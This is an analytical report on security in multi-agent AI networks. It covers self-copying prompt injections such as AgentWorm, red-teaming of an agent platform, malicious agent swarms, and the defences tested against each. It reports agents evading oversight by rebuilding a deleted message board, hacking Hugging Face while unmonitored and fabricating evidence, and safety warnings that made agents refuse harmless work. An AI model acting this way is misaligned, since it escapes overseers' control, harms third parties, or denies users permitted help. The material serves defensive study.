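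The warning is hard to evade because it describes an open request for copying, which an attacker can't easily leave out. Every idea that spread well in these tests needed such a request, because agents soon stopped passing on ideas with vaguer ones.

There is much less evidence that the warning would withstand a determined attacker. The search used only one model, which had already resisted every overtly harmful ideology. Papadopoulos and colleagues say their search method was sufficient for their purposes but not optimised. They also say that a jailbreak, a message that gets a model to disregard its safety rules, might get the model to disregard the warning too.

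A search of 150 versions is also short by later standards. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 test jobs to find an attack that spread reliably among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. Its search against Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant. Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage. Neither model had the warning, and a job is not the same unit as a version, but the comparison suggests that surviving a short search is weak evidence that a defence would survive one many times longer.

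OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a similar gap between results on ordinary tests and results against a trained attacker. OpenAI's latest models had little room left to improve on common robustness tests, but its earlier models were highly vulnerable to a model the company had trained specifically to find weaknesses.

An influence can also spread without making a request that the warning could catch. In *Thought Virus*, one agent's prompt gave it a bias subliminally, without openly arguing for anything. The bias then spread throughout a network of six agents, in both layouts tested, and could make other agents' answers less truthful. It weakened as it spread, whereas the infection rates of the action instructions held steady. The bias is therefore less suited to spreading through a large network, but an attacker may only need to reach a team of six.

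Self-copying text may emerge without an attacker designing it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI describes prompt injections that copied themselves into emails, files and chat messages. The injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, and had no observed effect outside the simulation.

### The price of suspicion

The warning tells agents to refuse requests to do something and pass it on, which would include a manager's message to "use the new test suite, and tell the engineers to do the same." The tests of the warning don't show how much ordinary work it would block, because the agents in them had no assigned project and little that they legitimately needed to relay.

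*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of this trade-off in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents, including a manager and an engineer who controlled the robot. Once the agents had started work, one of the other five received a malicious instruction meant to make the robot cause an explosion. The instruction could succeed only if it reached an agent that would run the robot.

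In one undefended run, the instruction passed from the first agent to a second, then to the manager, and then to the engineer, who carried it out. The agents usually rewrote it as a sensible order for the next agent instead of copying it word for word, so a filter looking for the original text would have missed most of the spread.

Peigné and colleagues compared two kinds of defence. In one, they gave every agent safety instructions to beware of suspicious messages. In the other, a "memory vaccine", they gave every agent a false memory of safely handling a malicious request unrelated to explosions. Each defence had a passive form, where the agent only refuses, and an active form, where it also acts to stop the spread.

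They tested willingness to cooperate separately, by giving agents requests that were odd but harmless. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Safety instructions, passive | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Safety instructions, active | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory vaccine, passive | 83.3% | 87.5% |
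| Memory vaccine, active | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented about half of the explosions, but agents then refused many more harmless requests. The active vaccine prevented slightly more explosions without measurably reducing cooperation. It was safer than the active instructions in only four more runs out of 180, so the two differ mainly in their effect on cooperation. This may be because an example shows an agent what an attack looks like, while a general warning makes it wary of anything unusual.

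The averages hide large differences between models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, active instructions and the passive vaccine both eliminated the explosions, but active instructions cut acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%, while the passive vaccine left it unchanged. The passive vaccine had no effect on GPT-4o mini, and half the runs still ended in an explosion. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, safety instructions increased the share of runs with explosions from 14% to 28% or 33%. Operators would have to test a defence on the model they use.

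Both measures are rough. A run counted as safe if the agents stopped talking or reached the message limit, so a defence that stopped the agents from working would have scored well. Accepting odd requests also does not show that agents work well together. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the attacks and defences did not adapt to each other.

Checking what agents save, unlike making them more suspicious, would leave them as willing to cooperate as before, but they might forget some of what their users had asked them to remember. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a general-purpose classifier looked for saved instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory produced by the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions.

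## Open agent networks that no one runs as a whole

In an open network, the agents belong to different people and meet on shared channels such as group chats and forums. Each owner can stop and reset only their own agents, whereas a company that runs its own team of agents can stop all of them and reset all their files.

Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, the program whose default instructions Papadopoulos and colleagues used in their chain of meetings. Owners install it on their own machines, choose a language model for it, and let it run commands, edit files and exchange messages on services such as Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Owners can add abilities to an agent by installing "skills", which are packages of instructions from a marketplace called ClawHub. Anyone can publish a skill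 there, and the only check is an automated malware scan.

OpenClaw agents also meet on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An early network of this kind attracted tens of thousands of agents within days and quickly filled with spam and scams, according to Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026).

A worker agent in a company's team can usually treat instructions from its lead agent as genuine. An OpenClaw agent in a group chat also receives messages from strangers, and under the default settings only the model's judgement determines whose requests it acts on.

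### What one message did on Microsoft's platform

Microsoft Research attacked an internal platform of more than 100 agents to find its weaknesses. Each agent acted for a human owner, and a timer activated it every few minutes. The agents had spent weeks posting on a forum, sending private messages, trading goods and voting on each other's posts. One company ran the whole platform, so it was less open than Moltbook, but the agents served different people and had to decide for themselves whom to trust.

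In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message asking it to disclose its owner's private data and pass the request on. All six agents in the test group did so, and each chose the next recipient itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached the platform's action limits. It set off more than 100 calls to language models, billed to the agents' owners. The platform also made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, but that probably did little to slow a request sent by private message.

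Six agents are too few to show that one message could reach the whole platform. A false accusation involved many more agents. The attacker got one agent to post a warning about another and prompted a few others to support the warning. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted the warning. Some agents invented evidence against the accused. One called the thread a "witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes.

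In the energy community, a false warning worked only if agents believed it and passed it on. Here votes strengthened its effect, because agents with low scores lost access to some of the platform's tools. Enough downvotes could have partly isolated an innocent agent, or one that defended it. The attacker never posted in the thread, so penalising the agents that did would not have affected the attacker.

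Attackers can also work through uninvolved agents. In another test, an attacker seeking private information about a user never contacted that user's agent, but asked a third agent to make enquiries. The third agent wrote its own questions, obtained a medical schedule, an emergency contact and other details over five messages, and passed them to the attacker. The victim's agent had no sign that anyone else was behind the questions, and the third agent's owner did not know they were being asked.

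Checking with other agents did not reliably help. When three accounts run by one attacker vouched for each other, many agents accepted this as confirmation and disclosed details of their private conversations. One added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Creating the extra accounts took only ordinary registration, so requiring several accounts to confirm a claim gives little protection on a platform like this.

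Some agents refused. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Resistance also grew without anyone planning it. One agent, whose instructions contained only a general request to protect its owner's data, began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post on the forum, and other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before.

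Microsoft Research describes a handful of cases but gives no refusal rates from before and after, so it is hard to tell how much safer the platform became. The principles spread through the same posts and votes as the false accusation, and bad advice could have spread the same way.

Microsoft Research suggests remedies such as quarantine for suspected outbreaks and limits on how fast and how many times agents can pass a message on. A limit of three hops would have kept the request for private data from reaching all six agents, provided the platform recognised each new message as a continuation of the last. The limit would not have caught the go-between, because its questions looked like the start of a new conversation.

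### How far AgentWorm spread

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a self-copying instruction could spread through a closed network of agents running the real OpenClaw software. A trial counted as a success only if the receiving agent saved the instruction in its configuration file, carried it out after a restart and passed it on. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

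The instruction reached the new agent through a web page, a marketplace skill or a direct message. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded:

| Model | Web page | Marketplace skill | Direct message | All routes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
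| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted about nine in ten of the skills. A model's resistance to web pages and messages from strangers is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will accept skills from a marketplace.

Repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. A safety test that allows an attacker only one attempt would miss much of the risk.

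Zhang and colleagues then followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The chains appear to have run on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest to infect.

| Route | Average length of chain | Success per hop |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Marketplace skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Direct message | 3.0 hops | 74% |

Direct messages were the most effective route for infecting a single Minimax-M2.5 agent but the least effective in chains. Each agent paraphrased the instruction before sending it on, so orders became suggestions and details became vague. The other two routes hardly weakened, because agents only had to point the next agent to a page or skill whose text stayed the same. Paraphrasing is an unreliable defence even for messages, since some reworded ideas became more contagious in the chain of meetings.

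The test channels carried little other traffic and no people were watching them, so Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates on real channels. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, points out that the examples OpenAI published of self-copying prompt injections in its simulations showed one agent reproducing an injection, rather than a chain of agents doing so.

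### More contacts or faster clean-up

Zhang and colleagues' results on network structure come from a model of 40,000 agents in which only the number of contacts varies. They did not run AgentWorm in a star, chain or mesh. In each cycle of the model, every infected agent meets k others and has a 63% chance of infecting each one that is still clean. Owners then clean up a fixed share, c, of the infected agents. While infections are rare, their number changes by a factor of (1 + 0.63k) × (1 − c) per cycle.

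The study's formula gives these long-run shares of infected agents:

| Contacts per cycle | Owners clean up 5% per cycle | Owners clean up 50% per cycle |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |

Reducing contacts helps a great deal if owners clean up quickly but very little if they are slow. The 0% also depends on whether the clean-up covers agents infected in the same cycle. If it does, one contact per cycle multiplies the number of infected agents by 1.63 × 0.5 = 0.82 each cycle, and the outbreak shrinks. If owners reach those agents only in the next cycle, the factor is 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13, and the outbreak grows.

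In the model, any agent is equally likely to meet any other, but a real network has popular forums and well-connected agents that could speed up the early spread. Every contact in the model also counts as a full trial with up to three attempts, which a brief exchange in a group chat may not allow.

### A complete defence that owners left off

OpenClaw includes a sandbox, an isolated environment that confines an agent's commands and file changes and discards the changes when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues compared it with restrictions on the commands an agent can run, using four of the five models:

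| Defence | Saved the instruction | Carried it out | Passed it on | All three |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the harmful action but barely reduced the spread. An infected agent under this restriction seems healthy to its owner while it infects others. Written warnings also had limited effect. The strongest, a warning to distrust requests for configuration changes, reduced full success only from 65% to 37%. The warning that stopped the mind viruses was about requests for copying instead.

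The sandbox stopped the attack in every trial because the agent could not save the instruction. It would presumably also discard changes that the owner wanted to keep, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure this. A sandbox might not stop an instruction that spreads without being saved, such as the request that went round six agents in one continuous chain on Microsoft's platform.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. None turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. The sample is small and includes many templates, and people who publish their settings may differ from those who don't. Of the 36 files that were backups of settings someone had used, 29 required users to authenticate. Their owners had thought about security, but authentication controls who can log in to an agent and doesn't restrict what the agent reads.

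Convenience probably explains part of this. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before giving it up. An owner who switches on the sandbox bears all the inconvenience, while other owners get part of the benefit because one fewer agent can infect theirs.

That benefit becomes large only when most owners take part. By the formula above, with five contacts per cycle, about 68% of agents would need a sandbox for an outbreak to shrink if owners cleaned up half of the infections each cycle. If they cleaned up 5%, about 98% of agents would need one. Thousands of owners deciding separately are unlikely to reach these levels, but OpenClaw's developers could come much closer by switching the sandbox on by default.

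### Many owners, few suppliers

Many different people own these agents, but the agents depend on a small number of suppliers. Four of the five models in the AgentWorm trials were regularly among the ten most used with OpenClaw. Skills come largely from one marketplace, and each conversation passes through a messaging service run by a single operator. None of these suppliers directs the agents, but a fault at one supplier can reach as many agents as a bad hub could.

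Hermes Agent, developed by a different organisation from OpenClaw, can also install skills from the ClawHub marketplace. Hermes scans skills before installing them. Its scanner blocked the original versions of the AgentWorm skill every time but let the adapted versions through. These succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model.

The same concentration makes repairs quicker. If 24,000 of 40,000 agents run on one model, an attack that works only on that model can reach 60% of the network, and one update to the model can protect all of those agents. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, its model for finding attacks, to train its production models, so any resistance they gain extends to every agent that runs on them. ClawHub can also remove a bad skill, which prevents new agents from installing it from there.

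Such repairs mostly prevent new infections and leave the old ones in place. In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times, and the instruction was still in the configuration file every time. Even if ClawHub removed the skill that delivered the instruction, those agents would still read it at the start of each session. Owners who run an old version of OpenClaw or a downloaded model also stay unprotected until they update it.

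Running agents on a wider range of models would limit attacks that exploit a weakness in only one. This would have been only a partial defence against AgentWorm, which infected all five models, including Kimi-K2.5 in 40% of trials.

### Who can isolate an agent

In an open network, several parties can each cut off part of what a bad agent does:

| Who | What they can cut off | What is left |
| :- | :- | :- |
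| The agent's owner | The agent and its files | Other agents that it has infected |
| The operator of a forum or chat service | The agent's account and messages there | The agent itself, and its accounts elsewhere |
| The marketplace | New downloads of a bad skill | Copies that agents have already installed |
| The model's provider | Access to the model on the provider's servers | Agents that switch models or run a downloaded one |
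| Other agents and their owners | Their own contact with the agent | The agent's contact with everyone else |

Only the owner can isolate the agent completely, because the agent runs on the owner's machine. The forum, the marketplace and the model's provider can act only under their terms of service. Someone whose agent is under attack has no authority over the attacking agent and can only block it, complain to a service or try to find its owner.

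Owners may also not know that their agents are being misused. An agent that spreads AgentWorm under restricted commands still does its normal work, and the owner of Microsoft's go-between did not know what it was being used for. Owners who do know still have to reset their agents at about the same time, because one infected agent can start the spread again. If each owner independently has a 90% chance of resetting an agent by a deadline, the chance that all of them succeed is 53% with six owners and 1.5% with 40.

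A channel's operator can act faster, but only on that channel. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had used a public wiki as a message board and made backup pages when the wiki's moderator started deleting their pages (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

Deciding which agent to isolate takes records as well as authority. On Microsoft's platform, one company held the logs and could trace a request from the attacker through the go-between to the victim. If the attacker had contacted the go-between on Telegram and the go-between had questioned the victim's agent on Discord, neither service would have had a record of the whole exchange. Discord's logs would have shown only the go-between asking for private details. Discord could have blocked that account under its own rules, but the attacker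 could then have asked another agent to question the victim's agent.

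## Coordinated malicious agents with and without a leader

An attacker who controls many agents can also give them a leader or have them coordinate as equals. Language-model agents can change their methods when something fails, unlike the zealots in a robot swarm, which repeat one opinion whatever happens.

### A hundred malicious accounts among a thousand

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared malicious groups with and without a leader in simulations with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. In one scenario, the malicious agents spread false news on a social network. In the other, they posed as buyers and sellers in an online marketplace and helped dishonest sellers. Each agent had an average 2% chance of acting in any time step, so about two malicious agents and 18 ordinary ones acted in each step.

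In the centralised groups, a leader reviewed the group's progress, chose tasks such as promoting a neglected topic, and broadcast them to the active members. In the decentralised groups, members could recognise posts that other members had written or supported, and each decided whether to join in. The agents also reviewed how well their past actions had worked and shared their conclusions with the group.

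To measure harm, Ren, Xie and colleagues counted only the reactions of ordinary agents: likes, reposts and comments on the social network, and sales and profits in the marketplace. They found that the leaderless groups did more harm in both scenarios, over ten runs per setting, but they plot the gap without stating its size. Most of the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The misinformation result was similar with Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size.

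According to Ren, Xie and colleagues, the difference arose because leaderless agents tried more kinds of behaviour and explored the platform more thoroughly, while agents under a leader came to behave alike.

### Many quiet accounts against one busy one

They also varied the number of malicious agents in leaderless groups from 1 to 100, keeping the group's total activity the same. Many agents that were each seldom active did more harm than one very active agent. A single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, perhaps because its activity led the platform to recommend the posts it favoured over other false posts. Harm rose clearly once there were more than ten agents, though each additional agent eventually added less.

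Variety may explain some of this, and so may reach. In the simulated network, any two agents had a 10% chance of being connected, and the platform favoured posts from accounts a user followed. An ordinary agent therefore had a 10% chance of being linked to a lone malicious account and a 65% chance of being linked to at least one of ten, and was almost certain to be linked to at least one of 100. These odds would produce a rise that levels off even if every malicious account behaved identically.

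Reach can't explain why leaderless groups beat groups with a leader, because both had 100 accounts.

### Variety or a weak leader

A leader reduces the variety of tactics a group tries only if it gives everyone similar orders, which a small model may well do as leader. Suppose one of ten tactics works and no agent in a group of 100 knows which. If a leader picks one at random for everyone, the whole group fails nine times in ten. If each member picks at random, about ten of them find the tactic that works, and the rest can copy it. A leader could do equally well by assigning ten members to each tactic and then ordering everyone to use the one that works.

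The leader in these simulations appears to have run on the same small model as the agents it led. Repeating the test with another small model doesn't show what a capable leader would do.

The closest test with a larger model suggests the opposite. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten agents promoting a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary users, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. In the first setting, the ten knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they proposed strategies every five steps, and an orchestrator combined the most common proposals into one list for all ten.

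| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reposts by ordinary users, per post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average number of posts in a chain of reposts and comments | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Similarity of the group's posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The groups with a shared strategy spread their posts furthest, even though their posts were slightly more alike, which counts against variety as the main cause of the spread. This evidence is modest because Orlando and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and the gap in chain length between the last two settings is smaller than the variation between runs. The orchestrator also compiled the members' own ideas instead of giving orders, so the third setting is a hybrid of centralised and decentralised coordination. Orlando and colleagues emphasise that the shared strategy added little once the agents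 knew who their teammates were.

Other work suggests that the effect of a leader depends on which agent leads and how capable its model is. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) studied non-malicious groups. In one set of results, groups with an elected leader scored 206 on a welfare measure, compared with 166 for groups with a fixed leader and 129 for groups with none. But only 53% of the groups with a fixed leader survived, compared with 80% of the leaderless groups and 93% of those with an elected leader.

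*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) tested teams of language-model agents defending a perimeter. Giving a low-cost model more authority over decisions raised breaches by 38 percentage points. A model close to the best available, given the same high authority, had no more breaches than the low-cost model with little authority. The teams decided by consensus, so the result concerns a model's authority in general, not a leader's.

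Model ability also matters in malicious groups that have no appointed leader. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated ten fraudsters among 100 ordinary users. Fraudsters running on Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the earlier study, deceived 2% of the users. Those running on DeepSeek-V3 deceived 11%, and those running on DeepSeek-R1 deceived 41%. o4-mini was an exception, deceiving only 6% despite having the highest general ability score of the models tested.

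In one example, a DeepSeek-R1 agent took the lead without being appointed and assigned roles to the others. This shows that a group that starts without a leader may later gain one, but a single example can't show that the lead agent caused the higher success rate.

The result that leaderless groups do more harm is therefore best treated as a finding about small models under one kind of leader. A more capable leader could plausibly reverse it. Testing this would require changing only the leader's model while keeping the members the same, which none of these studies did.

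### Warnings, bans and adaptation

Ren, Xie and colleagues tried three defences. They advised ordinary agents in advance to be sceptical, put warnings on malicious posts and products halfway through the run, or used GPT-4 to find and ban malicious agents every ten steps. Warnings worked best, followed by bans and then advice. The warnings had an unrealistic advantage because they covered every malicious post and no others.

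The malicious agents adapted to both warnings and bans. After their posts received warnings, they wrote many more posts in more careful language. After seeing others banned, those that remained behaved more like ordinary users, and GPT-4 caught a smaller share of them. GPT-4's average accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 91.3%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because only a tenth of the agents were malicious at the start, so a detector that never flagged anyone would have been about 90% accurate.

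Ren, Xie and colleagues present this adaptation as a strength of leaderless groups, but they give no comparable results for groups with a leader. A group with a leader might adapt faster, since the leader could send one new instruction to every member. It might also be easier to catch if all its members then changed in the same way.

The fraud study gives figures for similar defences, again for groups without an appointed leader. These are for fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3:

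| Defence | Users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 15% | 46% |
| Warnings on posts and in private chats | 10% | 50% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 7% |
| Every ordinary agent shares what it learns about fraud | 2% | 13% |

With no defence, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded between 11% and 18% of users across the study's tests with 110 agents. The fall from 15% to 10% with warnings could therefore be due to chance, but the other two reductions are probably too large for that. The monitor caught about three quarters of the fraudsters and banned no ordinary users.

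When agents shared information with their peers, it worked about as well as a central monitor, and nearly as well when only half of the ordinary agents took part. But this sharing depends on honest reports, and the false accusation on Microsoft's platform spread through the same kind of public warning.

Making ordinary users harder to fool had a similarly large effect. The share defrauded fell from 11% to 1% when these users ran on DeepSeek-V3 instead of Qwen2.5-32B. All these studies tested language models, and people may react differently to deception.

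### Removing a leader and removing members

If the members of a group only carry out orders, a defender can stop the group by finding and removing only the leader. This works less well if the members know the goal and can pursue it alone. In the simulations by Ren, Xie and colleagues, the 100 malicious agents' own instructions stated the group's aim. Removing the leader might have left the other 99 working as equals, the arrangement that did more harm, but the simulations did not test this.

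Members that don't know the goal can't carry on without a leader, but they are also harder to recognise as malicious. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude to split the work into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign when it was divided this way. The agent that divided the work would have been the best one to monitor, since the overall plan was visible there.

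The leader may also be out of the platform's reach. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. A manager with no public account guides the posting agents through private channels. If a platform banned every account that posts, the manager could still direct new ones.

Some groups may fall between the two types. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect agents that adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central node. Removing that node would stop the updates but leave the agents running. Such accounts are mostly warnings about the future. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

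A leaderless group has no single agent whose removal would stop it, so a defender has to find the members one by one. Small changes in the detection rate therefore matter a lot. When Ren, Zheng and colleagues let fraudsters learn from each ban, the share that the monitor detected fell from about 90% to 75%. Among 100 malicious agents, that would raise the number missed from about 10 to 25. If the attacker can open new accounts, the defender also has to keep searching indefinitely.

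Shutting down the channel a group uses to coordinate can help, but the members may open another. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents in separate experiments found one another and traded hacking methods on a message board over about two months. This contributed to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers shut the board down, but the agents rebuilt it.

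Anderson adds that OpenAI had cleared the board without detecting it, and had switched off its monitoring for these tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was not aware at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The case therefore shows that agents can rebuild a channel when nobody is looking for it, but not that they could do so under close monitoring.

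A platform can also limit what malicious agents do before it has identified them. In the fraud simulations, DeepSeek-R1 agents defrauded 41% of users when they could coordinate in private and 17% when they could not. A platform can restrict private messages on its own service, though real attackers could coordinate elsewhere. The fraudsters also succeeded more often in longer private conversations, with a success rate of 11% after five rounds and 60% after 40. A limit on messages from strangers might therefore prevent many frauds, unless the fraudsters learned to work faster, but it would also inconvenience ordinary users.

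Coordination also leaves traces, with or without a leader. In 41% of cases where a DeepSeek-R1 agent contacted a victim in private, at least one other fraudster had contacted the same person, compared with 6% for the less successful DeepSeek-V3. In the political campaign, the share of malicious agents' reposts that came from teammates rose from 82% to about 95% once the agents knew who their teammates were. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for such patterns across accounts instead of judging each message by its content. Attackers can learn to hide these patterns. Genuine grassroots campaigns can also produce similar ones, so banning accounts merely for acting together would silence some real people.

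## Designing an agent network that contains a bad member

The designer of an AI agent network has to decide who makes decisions, who may message whom, who may write to shared memory, who may isolate an agent, and how work resumes afterwards. Each of these functions can be handled centrally or by the agents, and a network can mix the two. In the energy community, for example, detection worked best close to the agent, while isolation was simplest from the centre.

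### One hub or three cells

A company with twelve agents could arrange them as a star, with one hub and eleven leaves, or as three cells of four. To compare the two, suppose that:

- One agent goes bad, and nobody isolates it before the fault has finished spreading.
- In the star, a bad leaf affects only itself unless the hub passes the fault on, which happens one time in ten. The fault then reaches all twelve agents.
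- A bad hub affects all twelve agents.
- In the cells, a fault always takes the whole cell. It crosses directly to each of the other two cells one time in ten, and takes all of any cell it reaches.

A bad leaf in the star affects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 agents on average. If every agent is equally likely to go bad, the average for the star is (11 × 2.1 + 12) / 12 = 2.9. For the cells, the average is 4 + 2 × 0.1 × 4 = 4.8, whichever agent goes bad.

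The star is therefore better if faults occur at random, but the cells are better if an attacker targets the hub (4.8, against 12 for the star). The star loses its advantage once the hub accounts for more than about 27% of faults. The hub's share would be 8% if faults were random, but it could be much higher in practice because the hub reads messages from every leaf and is the most useful agent to attack.

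The star's result also depends heavily on how often the hub passes on a leaf's fault. Changing only that assumption gives these averages for a random fault:

| Hub passes on a leaf's fault | Agents affected in the star | Agents affected in the cells |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Never | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 10% of the time | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 29% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 43% | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Always | 12 | 4.8 |

Real hubs cover this whole range. In the pipe-pressure tests by Wiesmeier and colleagues, the rate was 0% for leaders running stronger models. For leaders running GPT-4o mini, it was 43% or 100%, depending on whether they received a warning. The choice of model for the hub can therefore determine which layout is safer.

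Most of the affected agents are in the first cell. Blocking every crossing would lower the average number of affected agents only from 4.8 to 4, while splitting the agents into six cells of two would lower it to 3 at the same crossing rate. But smaller cells leave each agent with fewer others to share work with or check. The count also treats all agents alike, although an affected agent that can make payments can do more harm than one that can only read files.

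### Who decides, and who may message whom

A central decision-maker can compare several versions of the same work, which helped the hierarchical teams in Huang and colleagues' tests. Local decisions are faster, use information the central decision-maker may lack, and prevent a single corrupted agent from controlling every outcome. A reasonable compromise is to let agents make reversible decisions within their own tasks, and to reserve merging work, spending money and contacting outsiders for the central decision-maker.

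The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a human approve actions with high stakes. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that made that choice could exempt itself.

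Routing all messages through the centre lets one program check them. Direct links give agents a second source to compare against, but they also expose more agents to each lie. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues favour default deny, the security principle that a program may do only what somebody has expressly allowed. For messages, this means starting with no links and adding only the ones the work needs.

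Reid and colleagues (2026) rate fixed message formats among the most valuable technical controls. In their example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as free text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form instead, the empty fields for airport and cabin class would make the booking agent ask for those details. A form with no free-text comments field should also leave less room for injected instructions.

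### Protecting the hub

An operator who chooses a star can have a second checker examine the hub's important orders before the leaves act on them. In the twelve-agent example, suppose the checker blocks a share c of a corrupt hub's bad orders, and a blocked order affects only the hub. A bad order then affects 12 − 11c agents on average, which is fewer than the cells' average of 4.8 if the checker blocks more than about 65% of bad orders.

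A corrupt hub can try again, however. If the checker blocks three in four bad orders, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four gets through. Each rejection should therefore count as evidence against the hub. The checker also needs direct access to the user's request and the workers' output, since a corrupt hub could write a misleading summary of both.

Narrow permissions limit what a corrupt hub can do with the orders that get through. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In a coding team, the orchestrator could assign tasks but not run commands, a reader could open web pages but not change files, and only the actuator could release the finished program. No agent should be able to widen its own permissions, and any authority it delegates should expire.

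Agents also have to recheck permissions when they act. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose owner mistakenly sets its spending limit at $20,000, then cuts it to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A leaf that accepts an order just because it came from the hub has the same weakness.

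Finally, the network needs a rule for replacing the hub. If the hub falls silent, a named deputy can take over automatically, as the next robot did in the swarms built by Zhu and colleagues. If the hub may be lying, the decision to replace it should rest on evidence that did not pass through it, such as the checker's rejections or logs it cannot edit. Requiring two separate sources makes it harder for a bad leaf to unseat an honest hub. Until the deputy is in place, leaves can continue work they can undo and hold everything else. The deputy should not start from the old hub's memory file, which may contain whatever corrupted the hub.

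### Why copies of one model are weak checks on each other

A second checker adds little if it accepts the same false claims as the hub. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two checkers both accept as:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always err together. In tests of 15 models, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If each checker accepts 10% of false claims, the formula gives:

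| Two checkers | ρ | False claims that both accept |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different model families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10.0% |

Switching to another family has a limited benefit. Keeping the same family but halving one checker's error rate, from 10% to 5%, would lower the 4.2% to 2.9%. The measured benefit of switching was also inconsistent. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, both models in a pair accepted slightly fewer false claims when they came from different families than when they came from the same one (8.9% against 9.8%). With another, the mixed-family pairs accepted slightly more (8.9% against 8.4%).

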